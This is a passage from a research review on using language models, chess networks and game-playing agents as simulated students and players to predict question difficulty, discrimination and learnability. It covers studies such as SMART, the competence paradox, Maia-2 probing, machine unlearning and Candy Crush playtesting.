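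*Embracing Imperfection* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a student's past work in a more structured way. Its system extracts the concepts in 40 of the student's programming exercises and records how well the student has mastered each. It uses this record to predict the student's mistakes on 10 new exercises, then revises its own code until it contains those mistakes. Wu and colleagues used only exercises completed within a week, so that each student's knowledge would stay roughly constant. The simulated student is therefore a detailed model of what a student knows at one time, and by design it does not represent learning.

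Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, used it to predict the difficulty of questions with written answers, in four steps:

1. They fitted an item response model to real students' marks.
2. They trained a small Llama model to write a student's answer when given the question and the student's ability as a number.
3. They trained it further on pairs of real answers to the same question, using direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair.
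4. The model wrote thousands of answers to new questions, a second model marked them, and a new item response model estimated the difficulties.

The third step is the new part. Suppose a student with an ability of −1 faces a question of difficulty 0. The logistic curve gives a 27% chance of a right answer and a 73% chance of a wrong one. If this student answered wrongly, that answer becomes the preferred one, and another student's right answer becomes the rejected one. For a student with an ability of 1, the percentages are reversed, so a right answer is preferred to a wrong one. If a weak student happened to answer correctly, the researchers don't form a pair, because a wrong answer would have been more likely. The training therefore teaches the model to write worse answers when the prompt gives a lower ability. (The real marks included partial credit, so Scarlatos and colleagues used versions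 of the curve that allow for it.)

They tested SMART on 49 reading questions for sixth-grade pupils and 50 Java exercises from a university course. The table gives results for models with 3 billion parameters. "Follows ability" is the rank correlation between the ability in the prompt and the mark for the resulting answer:

| Method | Difficulty, reading | Difficulty, Java | Follows ability, reading | Follows ability, Java |
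|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play without training | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| SMART | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Copying the difficulty of similar questions | 0.60 | 0.19 | – | – |

SMART made the simulated students follow their assigned abilities much more closely, but improved the difficulty estimates only a little. On the Java exercises, ordinary fine-tuning had the higher correlation, but SMART ranked the exercises better (0.42 against 0.36). With 1-billion-parameter models, SMART did better on both datasets. These differences are uncertain because each round of testing used only about ten questions.

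On the reading questions, copying the difficulty of the most similar known question worked almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning. SMART also overestimated the difficulty of questions that asked for a main idea. Even its strongest simulated students tended to list facts from the passage instead of summarizing it. This could be a serious problem for judging machine-made artifacts, because a strategy whose value lies in one general idea might look harder to grasp than it is.

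### Questions that are hard only for people

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on four exams and obtained less encouraging results. They asked each model to estimate the difficulty of every question, and also had it answer the questions. They then fitted a Rasch model to the answers as if the 21 models were a class. The table gives rank correlations with the difficulty for real students, and the share of the hardest third of questions that more than 90% of the models solved:

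| Exam | Questions | Average direct estimate | Difficulty from the models' answers | Hardest third that nearly all models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 across the four exams, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. Telling a model to answer as a weak, average or strong student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

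Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over all the roles raised the overall correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise, since the roles had little effect on how the models answered.

In Acquaye and colleagues' classes, by contrast, higher-level pupils got more questions right. Their prompts described what pupils at each level could do, while Li and colleagues deliberately said little beyond "low", "average" or "high". Acquaye and colleagues' best models also made many mistakes of their own. Neither study shows which difference mattered more, but the second difference suggests that role-play may get harder as models improve.

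The two studies also got different results when they asked models directly for difficulty estimates. GPT-4o's estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with difficulty on SAT mathematics, but at most 0.15 on the NAEP questions. Li and colleagues gave the models the correct answers along with the questions, which may explain part of the gap. A poor result from one prompt on one exam doesn't show that a model contains no information about what students find difficult.

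### Separating strong students from weak ones

Test designers also want to know a question's *discrimination*, which is how well it separates strong students from weak ones. They often measure it as the correlation between answering the question correctly and the student's total score. A simulation can get every difficulty right and still miss this completely. Suppose half of a class is weak and half is strong:

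| Question | Real students, weak / strong | Simulated students, weak / strong | Overall, in both classes | Real discrimination | Simulated discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% / 85% | 80% / 80% | 80% | 0.13 | 0 |
| B | 30% / 90% | 60% / 60% | 60% | 0.61 | 0 |
| C | 35% / 45% | 40% / 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0 |

Discrimination here is the correlation between answering a question correctly and being in the strong half. It depends on the difference between the two groups' scores, while difficulty depends only on their average. The simulation ranks the questions perfectly by difficulty because it gets the averages right, but its "weak" and "strong" students perform the same. Fitting a Rasch model wouldn't reveal this problem, because that model assumes all questions discriminate equally well.

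*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in practice. The researchers used the same Cambridge reading questions and 42 models, including the more recent GPT-5.5. The questions were written for four levels of English, so the researchers compared only questions at the same level. When they asked the models to estimate discrimination directly, the median rank correlation with the real values was 0.012. The best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172.

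They then treated those 168 combinations as students, and correlated their success on each question with their scores on the others. This raised the rank correlation to 0.231. Most of the improvement came from differences between models. Keeping all 42 models but removing the role prompts gave 0.210, while using one model at a time, in its four roles, averaged −0.006. Models scored only 0.56 percentage points higher when told to be strong students than when told to be weak ones, and only 8 of the 42 had scores that rose from the weak to the medium to the strong role.

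With a correlation of only 0.231, the estimates can't replace testing on people, but they may still help designers decide which questions to check first. Reviewing the 20% of questions with the lowest estimates would catch 41% of those that discriminate poorly, about twice as many as reviewing a random 20%.

*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) had more success by training on real students' answers. Ormerod divided abilities into 20 bands, with labels from "Critical" to "Exemplary", and trained Qwen models to match how often students in each band chose each multiple-choice option. On 275 English questions with 754,000 responses, the best model's predictions for questions held out of training correlated at 0.503 with difficulty and 0.446 with discrimination.

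Language models can avoid this failure and predict how the answers of strong and weak students will differ if they have been given many examples of such differences on similar questions. As with knowledge tracing, no such examples would exist for an unfamiliar strategy.

Discrimination is relevant to learnability because greater skill changes how people answer a question like B. But discrimination, like Maia's ratings, compares different people rather than the same person before and after a lesson.

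### Questions the models may have seen before

Many of these exams are public, so the models' training data could include the questions, the answers or even the students' results. If a model did well on the exams partly from memory, its results would overstate how well it could judge a new machine-made strategy or puzzle, which wouldn't be in its training data.

Acquaye and colleagues argue that memorization is unlikely to explain their results. NAEP stores the percentages separately from the questions, and a model that had memorized the percentages should have been able to state them when prompted. This is reasonable evidence that the models didn't simply recall the percentages, but they may still have memorized the questions. A model that has memorized an answer may give it in every student role, which would make a hard question look easy. This could lower the correlations as well as raise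 them.

Models can memorize tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions and scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Those questionnaires are probably more familiar than most exam questions, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with NAEP. Chen and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination, because the Cambridge questions were public before many of their models were trained.

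*From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026), a study of 79 programming problems from 11 exams, applied a discount for problems that the models might already have seen and tested values from 0 to 0.40. Varying the discount shows how much the conclusions depend on it, but not what its value should be. Using questions that the models can't have seen is safer. SMART's reading questions came from a private dataset, so prior exposure is less likely to explain its correlation of 0.67, though 49 questions are too few to be conclusive.

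### Teaching a simulated student

Predicting a question's difficulty requires only one answer from each simulated student, but scoring a lesson requires the students' answers to change after the lesson in the same way people's do. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* similarly argues that a valid simulation must specify both what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes.

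Several studies have simulated how students do on tests after being taught. *Leveraging generative artificial intelligence to simulate student learning behavior* (2023) gave a language model information about students, such as their earlier test scores and how well they understood each slide of a lecture. The best correlations between simulated and real results on the final test were 0.59 in one course and 0.47 in another. *Classroom Simulacra* (2025) used students' past answers and the course materials to predict which questions the students would get right after a lecture.

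As with knowledge tracers, a simulated student can predict final test scores accurately without measuring learning. If a lecture added 10 points to everyone's score, a simulation that repeated the earlier scores would correlate perfectly with the final ones, but it would rate a useless lecture and an excellent one the same.

Other systems do try to make the simulated student change. *AgentSchool* (2026) taught a simulated middle-school geography class and recorded its average mastery, remaining weak areas and misconceptions. The experiment paired each of two kinds of simulated student with each of three kinds of teacher, one of which followed a fixed script. Such a comparison can show which simulator responds more to teaching, but not which responds more like a real pupil.

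*TutorGym* (2025) puts language models through tutoring software one step at a time, marks each answer, and keeps the marked answers in the prompt so that the model can learn from them. Researchers can compare the model's falling error rate with that of people using the same software. When the paper appeared, nobody had directly compared language models with older simulated students, such as the Apprentice Learner agents, on how well they reproduced human learning curves.

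A falling error rate is only part of the evidence, because a model could improve as fast as people for different reasons. It might copy the pattern of the marked answers, or it might already know the subject and only need to work out what format the tutor expects. To score a lesson with a model, researchers would also need to give the model and people the same set of lessons and compare their gains on unseen questions.

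A simulated student's prior knowledge also matters, because a model that already knows the subject has little room to improve. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a related problem for pupils who learn by teaching a simulated beginner. If the beginner knows too much from its original training, the pupils may stop explaining and accept its answers.

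## Acting like a novice and lacking a novice's knowledge

A simulated pupil can make the mistakes that a real novice makes from ignorance, even if it has the knowledge the novice lacks. Suppose an actor who knows algebra plays a pupil who doesn't. The actor has studied the pupil's homework and copies its errors perfectly, such as solving 3x = 12 by subtracting 3 to get 9. The two would get the same score on any test given before a lesson.

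A publisher then tests a new lesson on the actor. A printing error has removed the page that explains division, which the real pupil would need to follow the rest. The actor may not notice the gap, because they fill in the missing step from memory. When the publisher asks how the pupil would now answer, the actor has to guess how much the pupil has learned. If the actor assumes that lessons usually help, a useless lesson gets a good score.

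An experienced algebra teacher acting as a pupil might guess accurately how the pupil would do, so a stand-in can produce the right scores even if it already has the knowledge. But the teacher would be predicting the pupil's learning without learning anything, and the prediction would be only as good as the teacher's understanding of pupils.

Language models can imitate a novice convincingly. Keramati, Cao and colleagues, in *Simulating Students’ Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked models to write programs with one logic error of the kind a student might make. Two annotators then judged a mix of programs by real students and by Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which were which. They took 164 of the 196 generated programs (84%) for students' work, and rated the generated errors as more plausible than the real ones. However, the researchers don't report how many of the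 real programs the annotators took for students' work, so the annotators may have called most programs human.

The generated errors were also less varied and easier to classify than real ones. Faulty conditions and edge-case mistakes made up 68% of them, compared with 37% of real errors. Another 7% fitted no single category, compared with 28% of real errors, a group that included programs with several errors at once. The instruction to include exactly one error probably explains part of this difference.

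### The competence paradox

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* calls the underlying problem the *competence paradox*. Developers train a language model to be broadly capable, then ask it to behave like someone with partial knowledge. The paper argues that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its mistakes may be superficial changes to an expert's reasoning rather than the result of a stable misconception.

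The paper sets three requirements for a valid simulated student. They are easiest to see with a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column:

- **Fidelity of error:** the pupil answers 25 to 52 − 37, and makes the same mistake whenever a problem requires borrowing.
- **Epistemic consistency:** the pupil's mistakes and explanations follow from what the pupil is supposed to know, and don't change when the teacher rewords the question or keeps talking.
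- **Boundary of competence:** the pupil still gets 58 − 32 right, without using an expert's shortcuts or answering at random.

The proposed remedy is an *epistemic state specification*. This is an explicit statement of what the simulated learner can access at a given moment, what produces its errors, and how its state changes with instruction. The paper defines five levels and classifies five existing systems:

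| Level | What the developer specifies | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing | none of the five |
| E1 | A fixed boundary to what the student knows | GPTeach, HypoCompass |
| E2 | A state, such as a mastery score, and a rule that updates it | Agent4Edu |
| E3 | The misconceptions that cause the errors | MATHVC, Generative Students |
| E4 | A state and a rule of change fitted to real students' data | none of the five |

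To claim E4, developers must also test predictions of people's later answers and compare simulated learning curves with human ones. Scoring a lesson requires E4. At E2, good and bad lessons could get the same score, as in Bayesian knowledge tracing with a single learning rate.

Writing down a boundary doesn't make a model stay within it, and the paper doesn't test its proposed framework. MATHVC, a simulated mathematics class, has a separate controller that blocks or regenerates a reply if it mentions a variable the student shouldn't know about. This works only for knowledge that someone has listed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a more flexible approach. A second model estimates the probability that a person with a given background would know a fact, and uses that probability as the chance of accepting a reply that uses the fact.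 The second model would need to estimate accurately what people know.

Without such controls, models often show knowledge that a novice would lack. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils, each with at least one reply that broke the pupil's assigned profile. In the subtraction lessons, 67% of these violations showed knowledge or methods beyond the profile. In another 12%, the pupil recognized its own misconception or learned something when it wasn't supposed to. The researchers selected conversations that contained violations, so these figures don't show how often simulated pupils commit them.

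The researchers then repeated the questions that had led to overly competent replies. The original model broke the subtraction profile in 62% of attempts when it saw only the question, and in 70–90% when it also saw a conversation. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers chose moments when the model had already broken the profile during a conversation. More capable models generally broke it less often, but making a model reason for longer didn't reliably help.

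Other tests also found large differences between models. Liu and colleagues told models that their simulated student didn't know a particular fact, then asked questions meant to draw it out. Qwen3-8B revealed the fact in 51% of replies and Gemma-2-9B in 23%. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that in most replies, open-weight models used information their characters couldn't have perceived, while most proprietary models kept to what their characters could have perceived. Better models may therefore be better at acting like novices, but they still have the knowledge that novices lack.

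A simulated person's answers about what they know don't prove that the model is ignoring its own knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of certain real items, such as psyllium husk. When asked, the respondents never claimed to know them. In a separate experiment with the same instruction, respondents rated real items with favourable facts behind them 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". Real people who knew neither name might also prefer the real one, so a human comparison would be needed to show how much of this gap comes from knowledge the model failed to ignore.

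### What a chess model retains when it plays badly

It is hard to measure what a language model knows about algebra while it plays a pupil. Chess makes this easier, because a program can determine with certainty whether a piece is under attack, and researchers can change the player rating given to Maia-2 while keeping everything else the same. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses Maia-2 to investigate whether a model set to a low rating has less information about the position or just uses the information differently.

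Their first tool was the *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. After each of its two transformer blocks, Maia-2 summarizes the position as 1,024 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₂₄. The probe learns a weight w for each number and a constant b, and estimates

**P(concept is present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b))**

Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a player has a pinned knight, or whether the piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Each concept was present in half the positions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were about 96% accurate on average at every skill setting. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the information was present in nearly the same form at both.

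A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. For the next experiment, the researchers selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move from some higher setting onwards. They froze everything except the output layer, which turns the final 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. They then retrained that layer to pick the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts, and tested it on new positions involving the same concept. In another test, they left the network's weights alone and amplified internal features associated with the concept. The table shows how often each version chose the best move:

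| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Amplified features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The 14.4% is so low because the researchers chose positions where Maia-2 errs at low rating settings and succeeds at high ones, so it doesn't describe the model's general play at low ratings. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

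To check whether retraining had taught the output layer new chess, the researchers trained the layer using only the network's internal numbers at the highest setting. It still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. Since the output layer can only reweight the numbers it receives, the information it needed must have been available at low settings too. The retrained layers did badly in positions that involved other concepts, so they were not stronger players in general.

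Each retrained layer did have an advantage that a player wouldn't, because it handled only positions where one known concept mattered and the best move addressed it. This is a bit like a coach telling a beginner to check whether the knight on e5 is safe. A human beginner might also find the right move after such a hint, and anyone who knows the rules could work out most of the 172 concepts by looking at the board. The study shows that a model's bad moves aren't good evidence that it lacks information, but since no human players took part, it doesn't show that Maia-2 retains knowledge that weak players lack.

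Jiao and colleagues also limit their claim to what can be recovered. The rating enters Maia-2 before the output layer, and that layer is the same at every rating setting, so retraining it can't show where the rating normally changes the move. Their concepts describe only the current position, so the results don't cover planning several moves ahead. The results also may not apply to language models.

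Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied where the rating has its effect in Maia-3. The version he used has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are units that combine information from different squares. Litman switched off one head at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in the network's score for a given move. He then calculated the average depth of the computation:

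**depth = Σ(layer × effect) / Σ(effect)**

For example, if one head in layer 2 and one in layer 6 each have an effect of 1, the depth is 4. If the later head's effect grows to 3, the depth becomes 5.

For forks of the king and queen, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the depth by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on which piece made the fork. The depth also increased for quiet moves and blunders, but less than for knight forks. With knight forks, one early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later, more specialized heads contributed four to eight times as much at the top rating. Litman concludes that the model probably doesn't use wholly new circuits at higher ratings.

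This is compatible with Jiao and colleagues' finding that basic information survives at low settings, but some more advanced information may still be lost. Their fork probes test whether a fork is already on the board, while Litman studied moves that would create one. Finding such a move may depend on later heads that contribute little at a rating of 700. Probing for possible forks at each rating would help settle this. Litman's main results come from one model size.

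### Learning too fast

If a simulated learner already knows what a lesson teaches, the lesson may only prompt it to use that knowledge. It could then appear to learn faster than a person would, or to learn from examples that would teach a person nothing. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared how much simulated learners and people gained from a lesson.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* warns that systems relying on prompts alone can jump abruptly from novice to expert, and that trainee teachers will pick up bad habits by practising on a simulated pupil who masters a difficult concept after one simple hint. Conversely, a model firmly instructed to keep a misconception might hold on to it through a lesson that would correct a real pupil.

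Researchers could test the inference by teaching one real rule and one invented rule. In the programming language Python, the operator // divides and rounds down, so −7 // 2 = −4. An invented language could have an operator that always rounds up. People who have never programmed and simulated beginners would each study one of two lessons on a rule. The informative lesson would include examples that need rounding, while the uninformative lesson would use only exact divisions, such as 8 // 2 = 4. Everyone would answer new questions that need rounding before and after the lesson. If retained knowledge matters, the gains might look like this (the numbers are invented):

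| Lesson | People | Stand-in that retains the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real rule, informative | 40 points | 70 points |
| Real rule, uninformative | 0 points | 60 points |
| Invented rule, informative | 40 points | 40 points |
| Invented rule, uninformative | 0 points | 0 points |

A 60-point gain from exact divisions could hardly come from the lesson. The invented rule is there to check whether the stand-in is just a fast learner. If it is, it would also gain more than people from the informative lesson on that rule. Lee and colleagues apply the same logic when they pair real and invented items.

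The problem should be smaller for a strategy that a machine has just discovered, because no stand-in can have memorized it. But explanations of the strategy may rely on background ideas that the stand-in has learned and the intended reader hasn't.

### Removing the knowledge or never supplying it

*Machine unlearning* tries to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain data would have produced. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* applied it to Mistral-7B, a small language model, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. The study trained the model towards plausible wrong answers on up to 903 questions about 16 programming concepts, used 441 other questions to preserve the rest of its knowledge, and kept 730 for testing. The original model was about 85% accurate. Accuracy fell to about 75% after the lightest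 unlearning and to below 50% after the two heaviest versions.

The researchers then retaught the model, either by training it on the correct answers or through conversations with a second language model that acted as a coach. They trained the model on the coach's explanations, so this teaching changed the model itself. Both methods restored some of the lost accuracy, but the remaining gap was larger after heavier unlearning. The abstract claims that unlearning produces more novice-like responses than prompting does, but the paper lists a comparison with prompting as future work.

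Unlearning may only teach the model to avoid the right answers, leaving the knowledge behind them intact. This is plausible because the training rewarded wrong answers and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Maia-2 shows that a model's choices can change greatly while the information behind them stays readable, although its low-skill settings aren't a product of unlearning. In the one topic for which the paper plots the coaching round by round, the lightly unlearned model began to recover within the first few rounds, as expected if it needed only a reminder.

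The heavily unlearned models, however, are evidence that the knowledge was removed. Their accuracy stayed low through long stretches of coaching, which is harder to explain if they could still easily recover the right answers. Their explanations also became less clear, and their answers less accurate. But heavy unlearning might have damaged the models' ability to learn without removing all of the knowledge.

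Researchers could use probes to check whether the unlearned model still represents the concepts it is supposed to lack. They could also compare how quickly it relearns the material with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time. If the unlearned model is much faster, it has probably retained something. The study did neither, and it included no human learners to show what a realistic speed would be.

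A more thorough approach is to train a model only on material that the simulated person could have seen. Maia 1100 does this in part, because it was trained only on games by players in the rating band it imitates, but it was trained on far more games than any one of them has seen. Different players also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a network is trained on all of their games, so the network may contain more knowledge than any one player has.

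A language model trained only on primary-school texts might lack algebra, but it might also lack the general knowledge and language skills that let a child learn from a single explanation. Hand-built simulated students avoid some of this difficulty because their designers supply the basic functions the students need.

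## Difficulty and learnability in generated game levels

*Procedural content generation* is the automatic creation of game content, such as levels, maps and rules. A generator can make thousands of levels in the time it takes people to test a few, so developers also test levels with programs that play them. The survey *Deep Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (2020) presents this simulated playtesting as an indirect way to evaluate the generator itself.

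Many of these programs start with no knowledge of a game, so developers don't have to make them imitate novices. In principle, researchers can therefore measure how much a program improves at a game, but most developers have used such programs only to find out how hard a level is.

### Scoring a game by how well a program learns it

In 2008 Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to generate whole games. They assumed that a novice can't win a good game at first but can gradually learn to. *Automatic Game Design* (Togelius, 2008) explains how they turned this idea into a score.

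All the games take place on the same small grid, where the player moves one square at a time among red, green and blue "things". The rules set how many things of each colour there are, how they move, what happens in a collision, and what score the player must reach in what time. In a version of Pac-Man, for example, red things could be pills that add to the score, and green things could be ghosts that kill the player. An evolutionary algorithm generates the rules by repeatedly altering the best sets found so far. It scores each set in two stages:

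1. A player makes random moves. If this player can win, the rules get a negative score.
2. Otherwise, a second evolutionary algorithm trains neural networks to play the game. The rules' score is the best result that any network achieves after a certain number of generations.

The score therefore measures performance after learning, and the random player is used to check that performance before learning was poor. This check can fail. If holding the left key wins the game, random moves will probably lose, but an untrained network that always moves left will win at once. The game would then get a high score without any learning. Subtracting the untrained networks' results from the score would solve this problem.

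The method produced a couple of games, but Togelius found none of them very interesting. He left open whether people would enjoy the high-scoring games more, and whether the algorithm learns to play as a person does. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because evolution tests many networks and discards most of them, while a person learns from one series of attempts and might guess that something chasing them is dangerous.

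### Players with different goals

A level can also suit some players better than others because players want different things. In *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018) built "procedural personas", artificial players with different styles. Each persona looks ahead by simulating possible continuations. The usual rule for choosing which continuation to explore favours moves that have done well and moves that the program has rarely tried. Holmgård and colleagues replaced it with rules they evolved for the personas.

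*Improving Automatic Playtesting through Gameplay Simulation with Player Modeling Techniques* (Anghileri, 2018) describes five personas from earlier work on MiniDungeons, a small game. One tries only to reach the exit, another tries to reach it as fast as possible, and the others try to avoid damage, hit every monster, or collect all the treasure. An average over all players would hide differences between them. For example, if monsters surround a level's treasure, the persona racing to the exit may finish easily while the treasure collector keeps dying.

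A persona can be built without recordings of people playing, because designers can write down its goals. Anghileri cites a comparison in the game MiniDungeons in which personas based on designers' knowledge represented players' decision-making styles as well as personas based on player data did. But MiniDungeons is much simpler than most commercial games, and a player's strategy in a puzzle game can be hard to put into words.

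### Predicting how many people pass a level

In *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning*, Gudmundsson, Eisen and colleagues (2018) trained a network on recordings of people playing Candy Crush Saga, a puzzle game in which players swap adjacent candies to line up at least three of the same colour. The network learned to predict the move a person would make, as Maia does in chess. The researchers then had it play new levels and estimated each level's difficulty from how often it succeeded.

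The researchers worked at King, which makes the game. The blogger koaning, in *Playtesting Candycrush*, quotes their conclusion that the network can estimate a new level's difficulty in less than a minute. Human playtesting had taken seven days for each batch of 15 levels. The researchers also reported that King had used the network on more than 1,000 new levels, with stable accuracy. This is the company's own account, and koaning found the paper vague about the numbers.

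Anghileri's thesis, written with King, explains the procedure in more detail. The network receives the 9×9 board as a stack of 101 grids, which record the items on each square, the remaining goals and the number of moves left. It assigns a probability to each of 144 possible swaps, and the agent always makes the most probable one. The agent attempts each level 100 times, and a linear regression converts its success rate into a predicted success rate for people. The regression is fitted to older levels with known human results, so the agent doesn't have to pass levels as often as people do, as long as the relationship between the two rates is stable.

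Anghileri then tested whether simulating several kinds of player helps. In one version, he sorted 32,479 people who had finished the first 2,500 levels into six groups by how well they had done, and trained a network on each group. In another, he trained a single network that also received a player's average success rate, use of power-ups and number of levels played. On 414 later levels, both versions had a mean absolute error 13% lower than a network without this information. This test is fairly realistic, because the company would also be predicting future levels from past ones.

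Training an agent to imitate people requires recordings of their play, and the agent may fail when a level introduces something new. Reinforcement learning needs no recordings because it trains an agent to earn rewards, but the agent can play very differently from people. *Estimating player completion rate in mobile puzzle games using reinforcement learning* (2023) tested this approach on Lily's Garden. The agent played worse than people, and its best 5% of attempts predicted human completion rates better than its average performance did.

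Language models could play a new game from its written rules, without recordings or training on each level. *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (2024) had language models fight a series of bosses and measured how much health they had left. For GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, the correlation with difficulty for human players was as high as 0.871. But every defeat counted as zero health, so this measure couldn't distinguish narrow defeats from heavy ones.

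Agents that kept more health were also better at predicting which bosses people found difficult. The opposite happened with Wordle, where a specialized solver played better than the language models but its results correlated poorly with how difficult people found the puzzles. So an agent's playing strength doesn't show how well it will predict difficulty.

### Simulating players who give up

Game companies also want to know whether a level will make people quit. Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, studied this with data from 95,266 people and 168 levels of Angry Birds Dream Blast, a game about popping groups of bubbles in a limited number of moves. They measured two things for each level:

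- **Pass rate:** the average of 1 divided by the number of attempts a player needed. Someone who passes on the fourth attempt counts as 25%, and someone who never passes counts as zero. If everyone had a 50% chance on each attempt and kept trying, the pass rate would be 69%.
- **Churn rate:** the share of players who tried the level and then didn't play for at least seven days.

The researchers trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on every level, which took about 60 hours each. A regression turned 16 statistics about the agent's play into predictions of both rates. They then added a population of 2,000 simulated players with different levels of skill, persistence and tendency to boredom. For a level of difficulty d, the program does the following for each player:

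1. It draws a skill s and a patience t at random, from distributions centred on that player's usual values.
2. If s is at least d, the player passes. If not, s rises by a fixed amount to represent learning from the mistake.
3. A player who has failed more than t times quits. Otherwise, the player tries again.
4. A player who passes may still quit out of boredom.

Suppose d is 0.6, s is 0.45 and each failure adds 0.1 to s. The player fails at 0.45 and 0.55, and would pass at 0.65 on the third attempt. The player makes that attempt if t is 2.5, but quits after the second if t is 1.5.

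On levels left out of the fitting, the simulated population reduced the average error in predicted churn from 0.87 to 0.61 percentage points. It didn't improve the predicted pass rates, which were off by an average of 11.2 points without the population and 11.5 with it. An 11-point error could easily put two levels in the wrong order. When Roohi and colleagues gave the simulation the real pass rates instead of the agent's estimates, the squared error in churn fell by 71%, so much of the remaining error came from the agent.

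The average skill of the simulated population rose over the 168 levels because weaker players were more likely to quit, even though no simulated player learned from one level to the next. Some of the differences between Maia's rating bands may have the same cause.

Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, improved the agent and tested it against the same human data. The original agent almost never passed the five levels that people found hardest, so its pass rate could hardly distinguish between them. Adding tree search, which looks ahead before each move, raised its pass rates on those levels to between 15% and 60%. The researchers also tried using only the three statistics most closely related to human pass rates, and calculating two of these from the agent's best attempts. The mean squared errors in predicted pass rates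 were:

| Agent and statistics | Regression alone | With simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, 16 statistics | 0.0189 | 0.0195 |
| Original agent, three statistics | 0.0204 | 0.0198 |
| Original agent, three statistics, best attempts | 0.0174 | 0.0176 |
| Tree search, 16 statistics | 0.0204 | 0.0205 |
| Tree search, three statistics | 0.0192 | 0.0193 |
| Tree search, three statistics, best attempts | 0.0145 | 0.0142 |

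The best combination has a typical error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the original. Using the best attempts improved the predictions every time, but tree search made them slightly worse when combined with the original 16 statistics, although Roohi and colleagues conclude that both changes consistently helped. If they chose the three statistics using all 168 levels, the errors may be a little too low, because the test levels would have influenced the choice.

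### Passing by luck and passing by skill

Even a perfect prediction of the pass rate wouldn't show whether people can learn from a level. Suppose that newcomers pass each of two levels half the time. On the luck level, the game supplies a bomb in half of all attempts, and anyone who gets the bomb wins. On the skill level, the player has to save a special candy for the last obstacle. Newcomers sometimes do this by accident, and with practice they learn to do it reliably. With invented numbers, the levels might compare as follows:

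| Pass rate per attempt | Luck level | Skill level |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 50% | 50% |
| Random moves | 50% | 5% |
| Experienced players | 50% | 90% |
| The same newcomers after 20 attempts | 50% | 90% |

The two levels are equally difficult for newcomers, but only the one that depends on skill is learnable. A network that imitates newcomers would pass each level half the time, so its pass rates wouldn't distinguish them. Personas wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, because they differ in their goals, which may have nothing to do with saving the candy.

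Togelius and Schmidhuber's method would reject the luck level immediately, because a random player can win it. But this test is too strict for many good games. A random player sometimes wins at noughts and crosses, but people can learn to play it perfectly. Comparing the random player's win rate with a trained player's would be better. Roohi and colleagues' agents could provide a similar comparison, since each spent 60 hours learning one level. An agent's success rate would rise during training on the skill level and stay at 50% on the luck level. However, the researchers used only the agents' play after training.

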